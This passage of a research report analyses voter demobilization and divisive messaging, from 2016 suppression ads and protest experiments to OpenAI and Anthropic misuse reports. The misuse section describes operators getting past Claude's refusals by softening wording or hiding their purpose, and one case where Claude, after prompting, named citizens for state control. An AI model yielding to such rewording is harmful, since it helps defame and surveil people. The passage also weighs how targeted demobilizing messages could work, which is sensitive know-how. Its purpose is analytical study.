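Political campaigns have also tried demobilization in real elections. In October 2016, the journalists Joshua Green and Sasha Issenberg reported in Bloomberg Businessweek that Trump's presidential campaign was running three operations, which a senior official called "voter suppression operations", to lower turnout among groups in Hillary Clinton's electoral coalition that she needed. The campaign gave each group a different reason not to vote for her, and none of these reasons required liking Trump. It reminded left-wing supporters of Bernie Sanders, Clinton's defeated rival for the Democratic nomination, of her record on trade. For young women, it publicized sexual assault allegations against Clinton's husband. For Black voters, it revived her 1996 remark about "super predators".

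In 2020 Britain's Channel 4 News obtained a database of nearly 200 million Americans that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign had used. The campaign's data team, which included staff from the British consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, had sorted voters into categories. One was "Deterrence", which the campaign's chief data scientist had publicly described as people the campaign hoped would not vote. It contained 3.5 million Black Americans, who made up a much larger share of the category than of the electorate. The Trump campaign dismissed the report as fake news.

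The "Deterrence" label is good evidence of intent, but a database entry does not show that a person ever saw a message. Black turnout fell by about seven percentage points between 2012 and 2016, but some decline was likely once Barack Obama was no longer on the ballot. If researchers could combine the database with a record of which advertisements each person saw, they could compare people who only just fell into "Deterrence" with people who only just missed it.

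Cambridge Analytica's parent company, SCL, claimed a clearer success in Trinidad and Tobago. In a sales presentation shown in the 2019 documentary *The Great Hack*, the firm took credit for "Do So", a movement that encouraged young people to cross their arms and refuse to vote in the 2010 election. SCL said it was working for a party with mainly Indian support. By its account, young people of African and Indian descent both liked the movement, but on election day those of Indian descent obeyed their parents and voted. The firm claimed a 40 per cent gap in turnout among people aged 18 to 35, which it said swung the result by about 6 per cent.

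The demobilization in this story is unusual because everybody received the same message but families responded to it differently. There are good reasons to doubt the story. Trinidadians generally trace the gesture to Percy Villafana, an elderly man who crossed his arms to keep the prime minister out of his yard. The party denied hiring the firm. Overall turnout rose from about 66 per cent in 2007 to about 69 per cent, and the government was unpopular after a corruption scandal. Turnout could still have fallen among young Black voters, but the only source for that claim is a company trying to impress clients. The FBI's field offices had the same reason to exaggerate, but they admitted more uncertainty.

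### Suppression advertisements and turnout in 2016

The strongest evidence on demobilizing advertisements comes from the communication researcher Young Mie Kim. Kim's *Beware* (2018) describes how Russian accounts first attracted Black Americans with posts about racial identity and culture, and later sent the same people messages against voting. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Young Mie Kim's Research Featured in New York Times* (2019) also summarizes this sequence. By the time the messages against voting arrived, a fake persona would have looked like a familiar member of the community. One of the advertisements said, "No one represents Black people. Don't go to vote."

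In *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) then examined whether people who saw such advertisements voted less. About 13,500 Americans had installed a browser tool that recorded the advertisements on their screens during the last six weeks of the 2016 campaign. These recordings measure exposure more directly than the lists of followed accounts that Eady and colleagues used. Kim, Dahlke and colleagues later linked participants to public voting records.

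The researchers found 59,771 suppression advertisements on Facebook, using a broad definition that covered calls for a boycott, false instructions about voting, promotion of third-party candidates, and attacks on a candidate from that candidate's own side. Kim told Wisconsin Public Radio that the senders were after the "weaker links" in the Democratic Party. An advertisement that persuaded someone to vote for a third party could divide a coalition without lowering turnout. All the sponsors had avoided the official disclosure rules, but only some were Russian.

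The evidence of targeting is convincing. Non-white users in closely contested states received four times as many of these advertisements as their white neighbours, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities*. The pattern was strongest in counties where most voters belonged to racial minorities, and it remained after the researchers accounted for income, education and party.

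Kim and colleagues compared turnout among people who had and had not seen a suppression advertisement. They gave more weight to unexposed people who resembled the exposed ones, so that the two groups matched on 35 characteristics, including income, ideology and past voting. Turnout was 65.9 per cent in the exposed group and 67.8 per cent in the other, a gap of 1.9 percentage points that chance alone would rarely produce.

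It is less certain that the advertisements caused the difference in turnout. Kim and colleagues argue that people cannot choose to see an advertisement, so exposure does not reflect their own preferences. But advertisers choose people based on their characteristics. The Russian operators selected users by interests such as Malcolm X, and a sender looking for discouraged voters will tend to find people who were already less likely to vote. People who spend more time on Facebook will also see more advertisements of every kind. Matching people on 35 characteristics removes much of this problem, and a check against 2012 turnout found no sign of an earlier difference. Neither method can account for people who lost interest in the election in the summer of 2016.

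A bigger difficulty appears when the researchers split up the comparison group. People exposed to suppression advertisements voted slightly less than people who had seen only other political advertisements, but the difference was not statistically significant. They voted about as often as people who had seen no political advertisements. If the suppression advertisements kept people at home, people who saw no political advertisements should have voted more than those exposed. Perhaps they were less interested in politics and would have voted less anyway. But the pattern also fits the simpler explanation that ordinary advertisements encourage people to vote and suppression advertisements do very little.

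The voting records are also incomplete. A record shows that a person voted, but when the researchers found no match for a participant, they could not tell whether the person had stayed at home or the matching had failed. They used a statistical model to fill in the missing data. If matching fails more often for people who move house or rent, and advertisers also target those people, failed matches could account for some of the difference in turnout.

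Kim and colleagues report much larger effects among the people the senders targeted most. Among non-white voters in minority counties of contested states, turnout was about 17 percentage points lower for those exposed to the advertisements than for those who were not, though estimates for such small groups are imprecise. They also report a 14.2-point gap between exposed non-white voters in those places and unexposed white voters elsewhere, but this gap combines any effect of the advertisements with differences in race and place. White and non-white turnout differed by about 12 points nationally.

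They also say that the average effect amounts to about 4.7 million votes. This figure appears to apply the 1.9 points to all of the roughly 250 million Americans of voting age, which would be right only if every one of them had seen a suppression advertisement. If a tenth of them had, and the advertisements caused the whole gap, the loss would be about 470,000 votes.

A randomized experiment makes effects as large as 17 points hard to believe. Aggarwal et al. (2023) tested an eight-month, $8.9 million advertising campaign against Trump in 2020 on 2 million voters. The campaign raised turnout by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among people who leaned towards Trump, a drop that chance could explain. The campaign did not tell anyone to stay home or pretend to come from the reader's own community, so suppression advertisements might work better.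 But they would have to work dozens of times better to match the effect Kim and colleagues found in the most targeted group.

Kim and colleagues urge caution about cause and effect. Their study establishes who received the advertisements and shows a small association with turnout. That gives some reason to suspect the advertisements changed turnout by one or two percentage points, but little reason to trust the largest estimates. Even a small effect could decide a race as close as Wisconsin, which Clinton lost by fewer than 23,000 votes.

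### When a message reaches the wrong person

Targeting can backfire when people see a message meant for someone else. In *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity*, Hersh and Schaffner (2013) ran survey experiments in which Americans judged candidates who either promised to help a particular group or made a more general appeal. Members of the group rarely preferred the targeted promise, and people outside it punished the candidate enough to cancel out any gain.

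Whether a tailored message is worth the risk depends on how many of its readers it suits. Suppose it gains g points of support from each reader it suits and loses l points from each reader it does not, while a broad message gains b points from every reader. If the tailored message suits a share p of its readers, it does better than the broad one when pg − (1 − p)l > b. With g = 6, l = 6 and b = 4, it must suit more than 83 per cent of its readers. If the other readers merely ignore it, so that l = 0, the threshold falls to 67 per cent.

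A tailored message can reach the wrong reader if the sender has wrong information about the recipient, or if someone other than the intended recipient sees it. Private delivery removes only the second risk, but that is the main risk for a politician speaking in public. Trump's digital director, Brad Parscale, explained the appeal of Facebook posts that only selected users could see: "only the people we want to see it, see it."

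Disguising the tailoring may reduce the first risk. The candidates in Hersh and Schaffner's experiments named the group they wanted to please, so everyone else could tell the promise was not for them. GPT-4 had instructions to hide its use of personal information. Its mismatched arguments were half as persuasive as its generic ones, but they did not turn readers against the position.

Reaching the wrong person does more harm when the sender wants people to stay at home. A persuasive advertisement that reaches a committed opponent mostly wastes money, whereas "don't vote" can lose the sender a vote if it reaches a supporter. Suppose the message keeps 100 people at home. If 90 of them would have voted for the rival and the other 10 for the sender's side, the sender gains 80 votes overall. If the split is 60 to 40, the sender gains only 20, and at 50 to 50 it gains nothing. This gives senders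 in the United States a reason to target by race, since about nine in ten Black voters supported Clinton in 2016. Information about race is widely available and predicts the vote so well that senders do not need a psychological profile.

A sender who wants to divide a coalition has less to fear from a leak. If fishing families see an insulting message about them from a fake dockworker, they will blame the dockworkers. The sender suffers only if somebody traces the message, which requires a copy. Kim and colleagues had copies of messages from 2016 because thousands of volunteers let a tool record their screens. Facebook opened a public archive of political advertisements in 2018, but no such archive exists for direct messages or chatbot conversations, so outsiders depend on recipients to keep and compare them.

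## Experiments in which people choose whether to contribute or protest

In a laboratory game, researchers keep every message and can count what each recipient does next. A game can also give people a reason to care how many others take part, which a petition lacks. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) used a game to test whether an AI assistant that talks privately to each member of a group can make the group fail.

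### The flood game

Møller and colleagues recruited 1,283 people online and put them in groups of about five to play a collective-risk game, in which a group must raise enough money to prevent a shared loss. In each of five rounds, every player received ten tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool to stop a fictional flood. The target was six tokens per player, or 30 for a group of five. If the group reached it, players kept whatever they had held back. If it fell short, there was an 80 per cent chance that they would all lose everything for that round. Each token kept was worth five cents. Players saw the group's total but not what any individual had given, and could not talk to one another.

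A player who cares only about money does best to make up the shortfall if they expect the other four to fall slightly short of the target, and otherwise to give nothing. If the others give 24 tokens between them, the fifth player can complete the target with 6 and keep 4. Giving nothing would leave a 20 per cent chance of keeping 10 tokens, worth 2 on average. If the others give 30, the fifth can safely give nothing. If they give fewer than 22, filling the gap would leave the fifth with fewer than 2 tokens, so giving nothing is again the best choice.

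Players in the control groups made a choice without any persuasion. Players in the other groups made a first choice, encountered persuasion, and then made a final choice. Some read a short fixed message recommending generous contributions. The rest chatted for at least 30 seconds with a language-model assistant instructed to nudge them subtly towards giving more or, in other groups, towards giving less. Everyone in a group had the same kind of assistant.

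About half of the groups with an assistant had a personalized one, which also received information about each player's character. Before the game, players made nine choices about dividing money with a stranger. They might choose between 480 dollars each; 540 for themselves and 280 for the stranger; or 480 for themselves and 80 for the stranger. The researchers classed people who consistently preferred the first kind of split as cooperative, the second as individualistic and the third as competitive. The personalized selfish assistant had instructions to warn cooperative players that free-riders were exploiting them, and to tell individualistic players that every token they gave was money lost.

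| Condition | Average contribution (of 10 tokens) | Targets met per game (of 5) | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 6.30 | 3.75 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 6.35 | 3.76 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative assistant | 6.62 | 4.29 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative assistant, personalized | 6.57 | 4.20 | $0.71 |
| Selfish assistant | 5.62 | 2.54 | $0.54 |
| Selfish assistant, personalized | 5.41 | 2.04 | $0.49 |

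### Why small cuts caused so many failures

Average contributions were 14 per cent lower with the personalized selfish assistant than in the control groups, but groups met 46 per cent fewer targets. Five players needed to give 30 tokens between them to meet a target, and the control groups gave only slightly more than that, 31.5 on average. A small drop from 31 tokens to 29 makes a group miss its target, even though a larger drop from 40 to 32 would not. With the assistant, players gave 5.41 tokens each on average, or about 27 per group, so many more rounds failed.

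The 46 per cent figure therefore depends on where the researchers set the target. If they had asked for four tokens per player, the same cut might have changed few results. Similarly, in Granovetter's model, a small rise in one person's threshold can empty the square or leave it nearly full.

Players with the personalized selfish assistant held back 24 per cent more tokens than the control groups but earned 28 per cent less, because they lost those tokens so often. The result might have been different if only one player in each group had received selfish advice, since the other four could have covered a small shortfall. The experiment did not test this, so it does not show how much damage a sender could do by discouraging one chosen person.

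Møller and colleagues emphasize that the selfish assistants had larger and longer-lasting effects than the cooperative ones, whose influence faded after the first few rounds. Discouragement was also stronger than encouragement in the British net zero experiment. In the flood game, however, part of the difference may come from the design. The control groups already met 3.75 of their five targets, so an assistant could add at most 1.25 but could take away up to 3.75. Measured against these limits, the plain cooperative assistant achieved 43 per cent of the possible gain and the personalized selfish one caused 46 per cent of the possible loss. The selfish assistants also suggested bigger changes, typically cutting two or three tokens, whereas the cooperative ones usually suggested adding one.

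The selfish assistants also returned in every round, so their lasting effect does not show that players would have stayed selfish without them. The effect may have lasted partly because players reacted to one another. One player wrote, "I am not happy that people contributed way less last time," before deciding to stay at five tokens.

### Did the personal profile help?

Groups with the personalized selfish assistant did worse than those with the plain one. If the profile caused this, the result differs from most of the persuasion experiments, where tailoring added little. Groups with the personalized cooperative assistant met 4.20 targets per game, no better overall than the 4.29 met with the plain one. But the personalized version raised contributions among individualistic players, who presumably had more room to increase them.

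Møller and colleagues compared each selfish version only with the control groups, so the gap between the two versions, half a target per game, needs its own test. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that chance would produce a gap this large about 2 per cent of the time if every round were independent. But the same people play all five rounds and react to earlier ones. In the extreme case, where each group meets either all its targets or none, the figure rises to about 31 per cent. The true figure is probably in between, so the benefit of personalization remains unproven.

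The profile was also crude, and Møller and colleagues call the assistants "semi-personalized". None of the players were competitive, so the profile mainly separated cooperative people from individualistic ones. The plain assistant's messages were tailored too, because it had access to each player's first choice and past contributions and could respond to whatever the player wrote.

Even if the gap is real, it may come from the content of one argument rather than from matching arguments to people. The personalized selfish assistant was instructed to tell cooperative players that others were taking advantage of them, and the plain assistant's instructions didn't include this argument. It might have worked just as well on everybody. Researchers could test this by giving the argument to all players in some groups and only to cooperative players in others.

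The argument is close to a divisive message, since the assistant tells players to doubt their teammates. But the players had no factions, and the assistant could not blame a particular partner group. It mainly encouraged selfishness. Møller and colleagues asked players in an exit survey whether their trust in the others had changed, but do not report the answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that private conversations can reduce joint effort, but provides little evidence about whether they can turn allies against each other.

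### When a bigger crowd keeps people away

Players in the flood game risked a few cents, but field experiments have tested similar choices among people deciding whether to join a real protest. Some of the results contradict the idea that people stay home because they expect others to stay home too.

Every 1 July, the anniversary of Hong Kong's return to China, democracy supporters marched through the city. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, studied the 2016 march with students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. A week beforehand, they asked the students whether they planned to march and what share of the others in the study they thought planned to. The day before the march, they told a random two-thirds of the students the true share, 17 per cent. Two weeks after it, they asked who had gone. The published percentages for the 1,234 students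 who completed all three surveys correspond to these numbers of marchers:

| Student's earlier guess | Told the true figure | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17 per cent | 8 of 585 (1.4%) | 10 of 288 (3.5%) |
| Above 17 per cent | 18 of 248 (7.3%) | 1 of 113 (0.9%) |

Turnout fell by 2.1 percentage points among students who learned that more people planned to march than they had thought, and rose by 6.4 points among those who learned that fewer planned to. The fall is less certain, since chance alone would produce one that large more than 5 per cent of the time. Only 37 students in the whole study marched, so both results depend on the decisions of very few people.

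The two effects nearly cancel out when the groups are combined. Among students who received the figure, 3.1 per cent marched, compared with 2.7 per cent of the others, so a researcher who ignored the students' earlier guesses might have concluded that the figure had no effect. A sender who knew those guesses could have sent the same accurate figure only to people it would deter. This is better evidence for tailoring than most of the persuasion experiments provide, but the sender would need to know what each person expects others to do, which a file on age, party and personality would not contain.

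The sentence was also misleading without being false. It correctly reported that 17 per cent planned to march, but only 3 per cent did.

Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons why expecting a larger crowd might keep people away, though the evidence for each is only suggestive. First, once a march is large enough to make its point, further marchers add little. Second, larger marches may be more likely to provoke the police. The students expected this, although they also thought larger marches were more likely to succeed. Third, marching shows one's friends that one is committed, and it shows more commitment when few people march. Students who marched after learning that the crowd would be smaller than expected had friends with stronger anti-authoritarian views than other marchers did.

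Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021) found similar behaviour in Germany. For *Free-Riding for Future*, they surveyed 1,510 people in the country's four largest cities around the global climate strike of 2019 and told a random selection of them about others' plans. Each extra percentage point of turnout that people expected from others lowered their own chance of going by 0.67 points on average. In a statement from the University of Hamburg (2023), Perino advised organizers not to exaggerate the expected crowd, because this could deter people who prefer medium-sized protests. CLICCS (2023), a climate research group at the university, presented the results as support for holding many local protests at once instead of a single central one.

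Committed activists can respond in the same way. *Political Activists as Free Riders* (Hager, Hensel and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with a major European party during a national election. Canvassers did less canvassing after learning that more of their colleagues would take part than they had believed.

### When a bigger crowd draws people in

The same information can have opposite effects on two groups at the same event. *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements* (Hager, Hensel and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,464 potential protesters, recruited before rallies by the right-wing party Alternative for Germany (AfD) in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019. Some supported the AfD and others the left-wing counterprotests. The researchers collected real turnout forecasts from police, journalists and academics, then showed each person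 either a high or a low forecast for each side, such as 10,000 or 5,000 in Berlin.

A high forecast for their own side made AfD supporters 6.1 percentage points less likely to say they would attend and left-wing supporters 5.8 points more likely. The forecast for the opposing side had no detectable effect on either group.

These results mostly reflect people's intentions. The researchers asked people to send a photograph of themselves at the protest, but few did in Berlin and nobody did in Erfurt. The Berlin photographs point in the same direction as the intentions, though the result for AfD supporters could easily be due to chance.

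Hager and colleagues attribute the difference to social motives. The left-wing supporters knew more people who protested and had been to more protests. Their events featured music and parties, while the AfD's consisted of speeches. Counterprotesters could also expect more approval, since 43 per cent of Germans in a separate survey said they would praise the Berlin counterprotesters and only 20 per cent would praise the AfD's marchers. A larger crowd makes a party better and public praise more likely, and these benefits may outweigh the temptation to leave protesting to others. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not vary any of these conditions, and the two sides differed in many other ways.

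The political setting probably matters too. Cantoni and colleagues expect crowds to deter people from joining mainly in long-running movements under governments that tolerate small protests, where one more march is rarely decisive and a very large one might bring a crackdown. Where any protest is illegal, police will probably act whatever its size, so each person is safer in a larger crowd. A single uprising that will either topple a government or fail also gives people more reason to join once others have. Granovetter's model may therefore describe a revolution better than an annual march.

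In *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders*, Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) report two survey experiments conducted during a German national election. People who learned about turnout at large climate demonstrations rated the movement as more effective, but their environmental attitudes and voting intentions stayed the same. Seeing the movement as more effective might lead some of them to join the next protest, or convince them that they aren't needed.

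These results make demobilization harder than it looks, because an opponent would have to know how a particular audience responds to expected turnout. A rumour that nobody is coming could increase turnout among people like the Hong Kong students, while an announcement of an enormous crowd could bring out people like the German counterprotesters. The German rallies suggest that even two groups in the same city can respond differently.

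### Friends and strangers

The identity of the other participants matters as well as their number. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) returned to the same Hong Kong university for the 2017 march. They offered randomly chosen students HK$350 to help estimate the size of the crowd, which required going to the march. They made some of the other students a similar offer to count metro passengers, to separate the effect of marching from the effect of being paid. They also varied the share of students who received the march offer in each course group (students of the same subject and year), from almost none in some groups to half or three-quarters in others.

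The offer raised turnout in 2017 by about 10 percentage points, regardless of the share of classmates who also received it. In 2018, when there was no payment, the offer's lasting effect depended heavily on that share. Students who had received the offer were about 8 points more likely to march in 2018 than classmates who had not, in course groups where three-quarters had received it. The difference was about 3 points where half had received it, and it disappeared or even reversed where almost nobody had.

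Bursztyn and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the students' political beliefs or preferences explained this. The students who kept marching had made more new or closer friends who were politically active, and they were more likely to follow through on plans to march. In the earlier experiment, students had learned about the plans of hundreds of classmates, most of them presumably strangers. Expecting strangers to attend may make a student feel less needed, while having friends there makes the day more enjoyable and easier to arrange.

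This suggests that damage to friendships within a coalition could last longer than the effect of a pessimistic forecast. If a campaign kept half of a local chapter at home one year, the members might lose the ties that would have brought them back the next. But the experiment tested only encouraging people to march, and people who already know each other well may not need to march together to stay friends.

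### The experiment still missing

None of these experiments sent separate messages to two allied factions and measured whether they kept working together. The German study came close because the counterprotests were coalitions of parties, trade unions and other organizations, but each forecast gave a single number for the whole alliance.

Researchers could fill this gap with a modified flood game. Each group would have six players, three from each of two organizations that already cooperate, such as a dockworkers' union and an association of fishing families. The target would be 36 tokens, and three players can give at most 30, so neither side could reach it alone. The researchers would randomly assign whole groups to one of four versions of the game.

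| Version | Dockworkers' assistant | Fishing families' assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Discusses the rules | Discusses the rules |
| Selfish | Says to keep your tokens | Says to keep your tokens |
| Same blame | Says the other side is holding back | Says the other side is holding back |
| Separate blame | Says the families care only about their catch | Says the dockworkers have made a private deal |

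Comparing the second and third versions would show whether blaming a partner does more harm than encouraging selfishness. Comparing the third and fourth would show whether writing separately to each side adds to the harm, provided the shared accusation is the most damaging one the researchers found in earlier trials.

Besides counting contributions, the researchers should ask players before and after the game how much they trust each side. They could also let either side leave before the last round and play alone for a smaller prize, which would count as a formal split. They could then add two rounds without an assistant to see whether the damage lasts. In half of the groups, the two sides could compare the messages they received, to test whether openness protects them.

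The experiment would need to be large because players in a group influence one another, so each group counts as only one independent result. If the number of targets met per game has a standard deviation of 1.8, which is plausible for five rounds, it would take about 200 groups per version to reliably detect a difference of half a target. With six players per group, that is 1,200 people per version, almost as many as Møller and colleagues recruited for all six of their conditions.

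A field version could use the German design but replace the opponent with an ally. Before a joint march, researchers would show union members a genuine high or low forecast of how many environmentalists will come, and show environmentalists a genuine forecast for the union. This would test whether an ally's expected turnout makes people more likely to join, makes them less likely to, or has no effect, as opponents' turnout had none in the German experiment. The researchers could also vary the share of each local branch that receives a message, as in the second Hong Kong experiment, to see whether the effect depends on what a person's friends have heard.

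Sending real allies false accusations about each other would be much harder to justify. Bursztyn and colleagues judged their risks minimal because the marches were legal and had always been peaceful, and their payments raised total attendance by only about 0.1 per cent. Even so, a national security law took effect in Hong Kong three years after the first of those marches. Researchers who set two organizations against each other could tell everyone the truth afterwards but could not be sure that trust would return. They could more safely randomize a protection, such as a shared channel where partner branches compare the messages they receive, and measure whether those branches cooperate more when someone else tries to divide them.

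## Campaigns against oppositions run with ChatGPT and Claude, 2025–2026

Political operators already send allies false accusations about one another, which a researcher could hardly justify doing, and some operators now write the messages with AI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sometimes catch them. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Because operators have to type out what they want, these reports reveal intentions that outsiders could once learn only from internal files, such as the FBI's.

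The reports contain much less information about effects. Anthropic cannot see what happens to material after it leaves Claude, and has to look for it on social media or ask other companies. It also chose its cases because they were notable, so the cases don't show how common this kind of use is.

### China's "cyber special operations"

In OpenAI's main case, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement mostly wanted help polishing status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of the Communist Party at home and abroad. According to one report, the user's province alone had 300 operators, and other reports mentioned similar teams elsewhere.

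The user mentioned more than 100 tactics. Operators flooded critics' conversations with irrelevant posts, reported their accounts for invented offences, and targeted their families and their mental health. They also tried to stoke tensions in dissident communities. The fabricated posts from Zhanggong a decade earlier had mostly praised the state and attacked nobody.

The closest OpenAI comes to a detailed example of stoking tensions is a smear against three dissidents. One of them, Wang Dan, a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests, had previously been accused of sexual abuse. According to the user, operators invented claims that tied all three to the scandal. OpenAI searched for the three names together and found matching posts on Reddit, YouTube, Tumblr and other sites, starting around mid-2023.

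The Stasi's directive recommended the same mixture of a checkable fact and false claims that are hard to disprove. But this smear attacked the three people as a group, so it seems more likely to have driven away supporters than to have turned the three against one another. Two of them might still have resented being linked to the third's scandal.

In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister and had criticized human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The proposed campaign would attack her on subjects including immigration and her supposed links to the far right, and try to stir up anger about the cost of living and American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user returned and had ChatGPT edit a status report on a campaign with nearly the same outline, which the operators had evidently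 gone ahead with without the model's help.

OpenAI's investigators found some of the posts through a hashtag in the status report. Hardly anyone had seen them. The campaign's YouTube videos had at most four views each, and its most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

The wider programme also drew little public engagement. One update recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of the posts (0.3 per cent) drew more than 300 shares or comments. The user also reported that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up entirely. OpenAI takes these claims seriously but could not confirm most of them, and the user, like the FBI's field offices, had an incentive to report success to superiors. Three of the accounts the user described attacking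 were still active at the end of November 2025.

Even if some dissidents did go quiet, the posts may not be the reason, because the people who received the messages were also under other kinds of pressure, as were those who received the Stasi's letters. The user described operators who posed as American immigration officials to warn one dissident, and plain-clothes officers who put up hostile posters near the homes of another critic's relatives.

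### An opposition group attacks its rivals

The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK) is an exiled group that wants to overthrow the Islamic Republic. It also opposes the monarchists, who support the Pahlavis, the family of Iran's last shah. Anthropic found that people aligned with the MEK were sharing an AI agent built on Claude, and that at least four of them worked for the official media of the MEK's political wing. Anthropic thinks they were probably directed centrally but could not verify this.

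The operators had Claude imitate a real activist, using about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to copy his style. Claude then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. The operators also built psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran from about 51,944 archived messages, which would take a person 144 hours to read at ten seconds each. They collected material from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history.

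They attacked the monarchists as well as the government. They circulated a fabricated video about a member of the Pahlavi family and used the slogan "Neither Shah Nor Sheikh". They also replaced "Woman, Life, Freedom", the slogan of the 2022 protests, with the MEK's "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". On Instagram, they avoided naming the group at first, so the posts looked like neutral news.

Some of this is ordinary politics. An opposition group may argue openly against restoring the monarchy, as in "Neither Shah Nor Sheikh." The fake video and the impersonation are different, because they work only if the audience does not know they are fake.

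This is the closest case in either report to a modern version of the FBI's letters, because it combines private conversation, a trusted name and a file on the recipient. But the MEK and the monarchists were already rivals, so there was no coalition to break. Anthropic thinks the operators sorted people to tailor messages to them, but it does not describe a message written from one of the profiles. It also does not report any refusals by Claude in this case. The group's own media and supporting accounts distributed the material, and Anthropic could not establish how many real people responded.

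### Announcing a split in Kenya

A single operator in Kenya used Claude to write political posts in batches of 50, instructing it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Some posts praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the United Opposition, a coalition preparing for the 2027 election, was breaking apart, and singled out two of its leading politicians, Rigathi Gachagua and former president Uhuru Kenyatta. The operator had already decided on the topics and arguments, and used Claude to produce many posts that sounded natural. Anthropic mentions no refusals in this case either.

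These posts said that the partnership was failing, without accusing anyone of betrayal. That claim alone could damage the partnership, because a party that expects its partners to leave has a reason to make other plans first. Supporters might also see less point in voting for a coalition that will not last. A newspaper columnist could honestly write the same sentence, so the wording alone would not show that anything was wrong, but the operator's request for 50 made-up ordinary citizens did.

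The posts were hardly tailored, since every reader could see the same ones. The operator used the same template to advertise shops and may have thought of the work as marketing. Anthropic suspects a link to the ruling coalition but did not identify a client. It found that the posts never spread beyond a cluster of fake accounts and local influencers.

### A platform for 222 constituencies

The Malaysian case was the most ambitious attempt to tailor messages. An Istanbul technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, used Claude to build a platform for manipulating elections and sold access to it. The platform combined census data with millions of voter records to profile all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty, the country's most sensitive divisions. It also ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse. The operators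 produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society organizations.

Claude refused some of this work. It identified one dossier as material for political defamation and objected to language that openly described a psychological operation. The operators then negotiated milder wording and continued working toward the same goal.

The platform's dashboards recorded millions of views for one senior official, but they came from the fake accounts. Anthropic found no sign that the material had spread among real Malaysians. The company had registered the news site only in May 2026, and a linked YouTube channel had published a single video. The company had also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

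Tailoring messages to individuals made them little more persuasive in most of the experiments, and tailoring them to a constituency is far less precise. But the Malaysian platform could have been used to tell people in one constituency that neighbouring constituencies were the problem, and the experiments did not test messages of that kind.

### Telling each side what it wants to hear

Several other operations in Anthropic's report worked on more than one side of a dispute. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. It repeatedly had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, and added politics to stories that had none. The company changed sides depending on who was paying, so it may have been trying to make money rather than to divide people. Most of the articles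 drew little visible response.

A surveillance business that studied social media users in Iran and the Gulf had Claude write posts for invented people who supported the Iranian government and for others who opposed it. Anthropic suspects that the business meant to use these personas to influence both the government's supporters and its opponents, but caught the project while it was still a pilot.

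In Bangladesh, one man rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 300 false stories for rural supporters of the Awami League, the party an uprising removed from power in 2024. He wrote that "no one knows the news is fake." The stories accused the party's opponents, including leaders of the student protests, of serving foreign powers.

### After a refusal

Operators who met a refusal usually kept going. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator who fed stories to a local radio station asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The operator also had Claude score the station's staff, partly on their politics. When Claude pointed out the political criterion, the operator gave it a neutral name and kept it.

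A Chinese user linked to the security services asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as people to control, including some who might travel to file complaints against officials. Anthropic describes this as a failure of its safeguards.

In these cases Claude objected when operators stated the purpose of their requests, but helped once they disguised it. The Takaichi case ended differently because the operators had other tools and didn't need ChatGPT's help.

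These examples probably make refusals look less effective than they are, because people who give up after the first refusal do not build networks of fake accounts and so do not appear in case studies. Neither company reports how many people asked for similar help, were refused and stopped.

### Working out what people believe

The FBI needed informers to learn who held which opinions, but a language model can make a reasonable guess from people's public posts, even those that aren't about politics.

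Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested this with GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They used 22,265 arguments by 3,511 Debate.org members who identified themselves as Republicans or Democrats, and comments by 1,992 Reddit users. They judged the Reddit users' party from their activity in two partisan forums. The models guessed each person's party and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues scored the guesses on a scale where random guessing would score about 0.5 and perfect guessing 1.

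GPT-4o scored only 0.61 on Reddit when guessing from a single text on a non-political subject. The score rose to 0.80 when the researchers combined guesses about the same person and kept only those in which the model was most confident. The equivalent score on Debate.org was 0.69. Texts about religion revealed nearly as much as texts about politics, while those about sport, music and fashion revealed less. The models still did well after the researchers filtered out texts that might contain hidden political content.

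A score of 0.80 means roughly four correct guesses in five. In the earlier example of a tailored message competing with a broad one, that is slightly too few if readers the tailored message wasn't meant for turn against the sender, but enough if they ignore it. Both models are old, and current ones may well do better.

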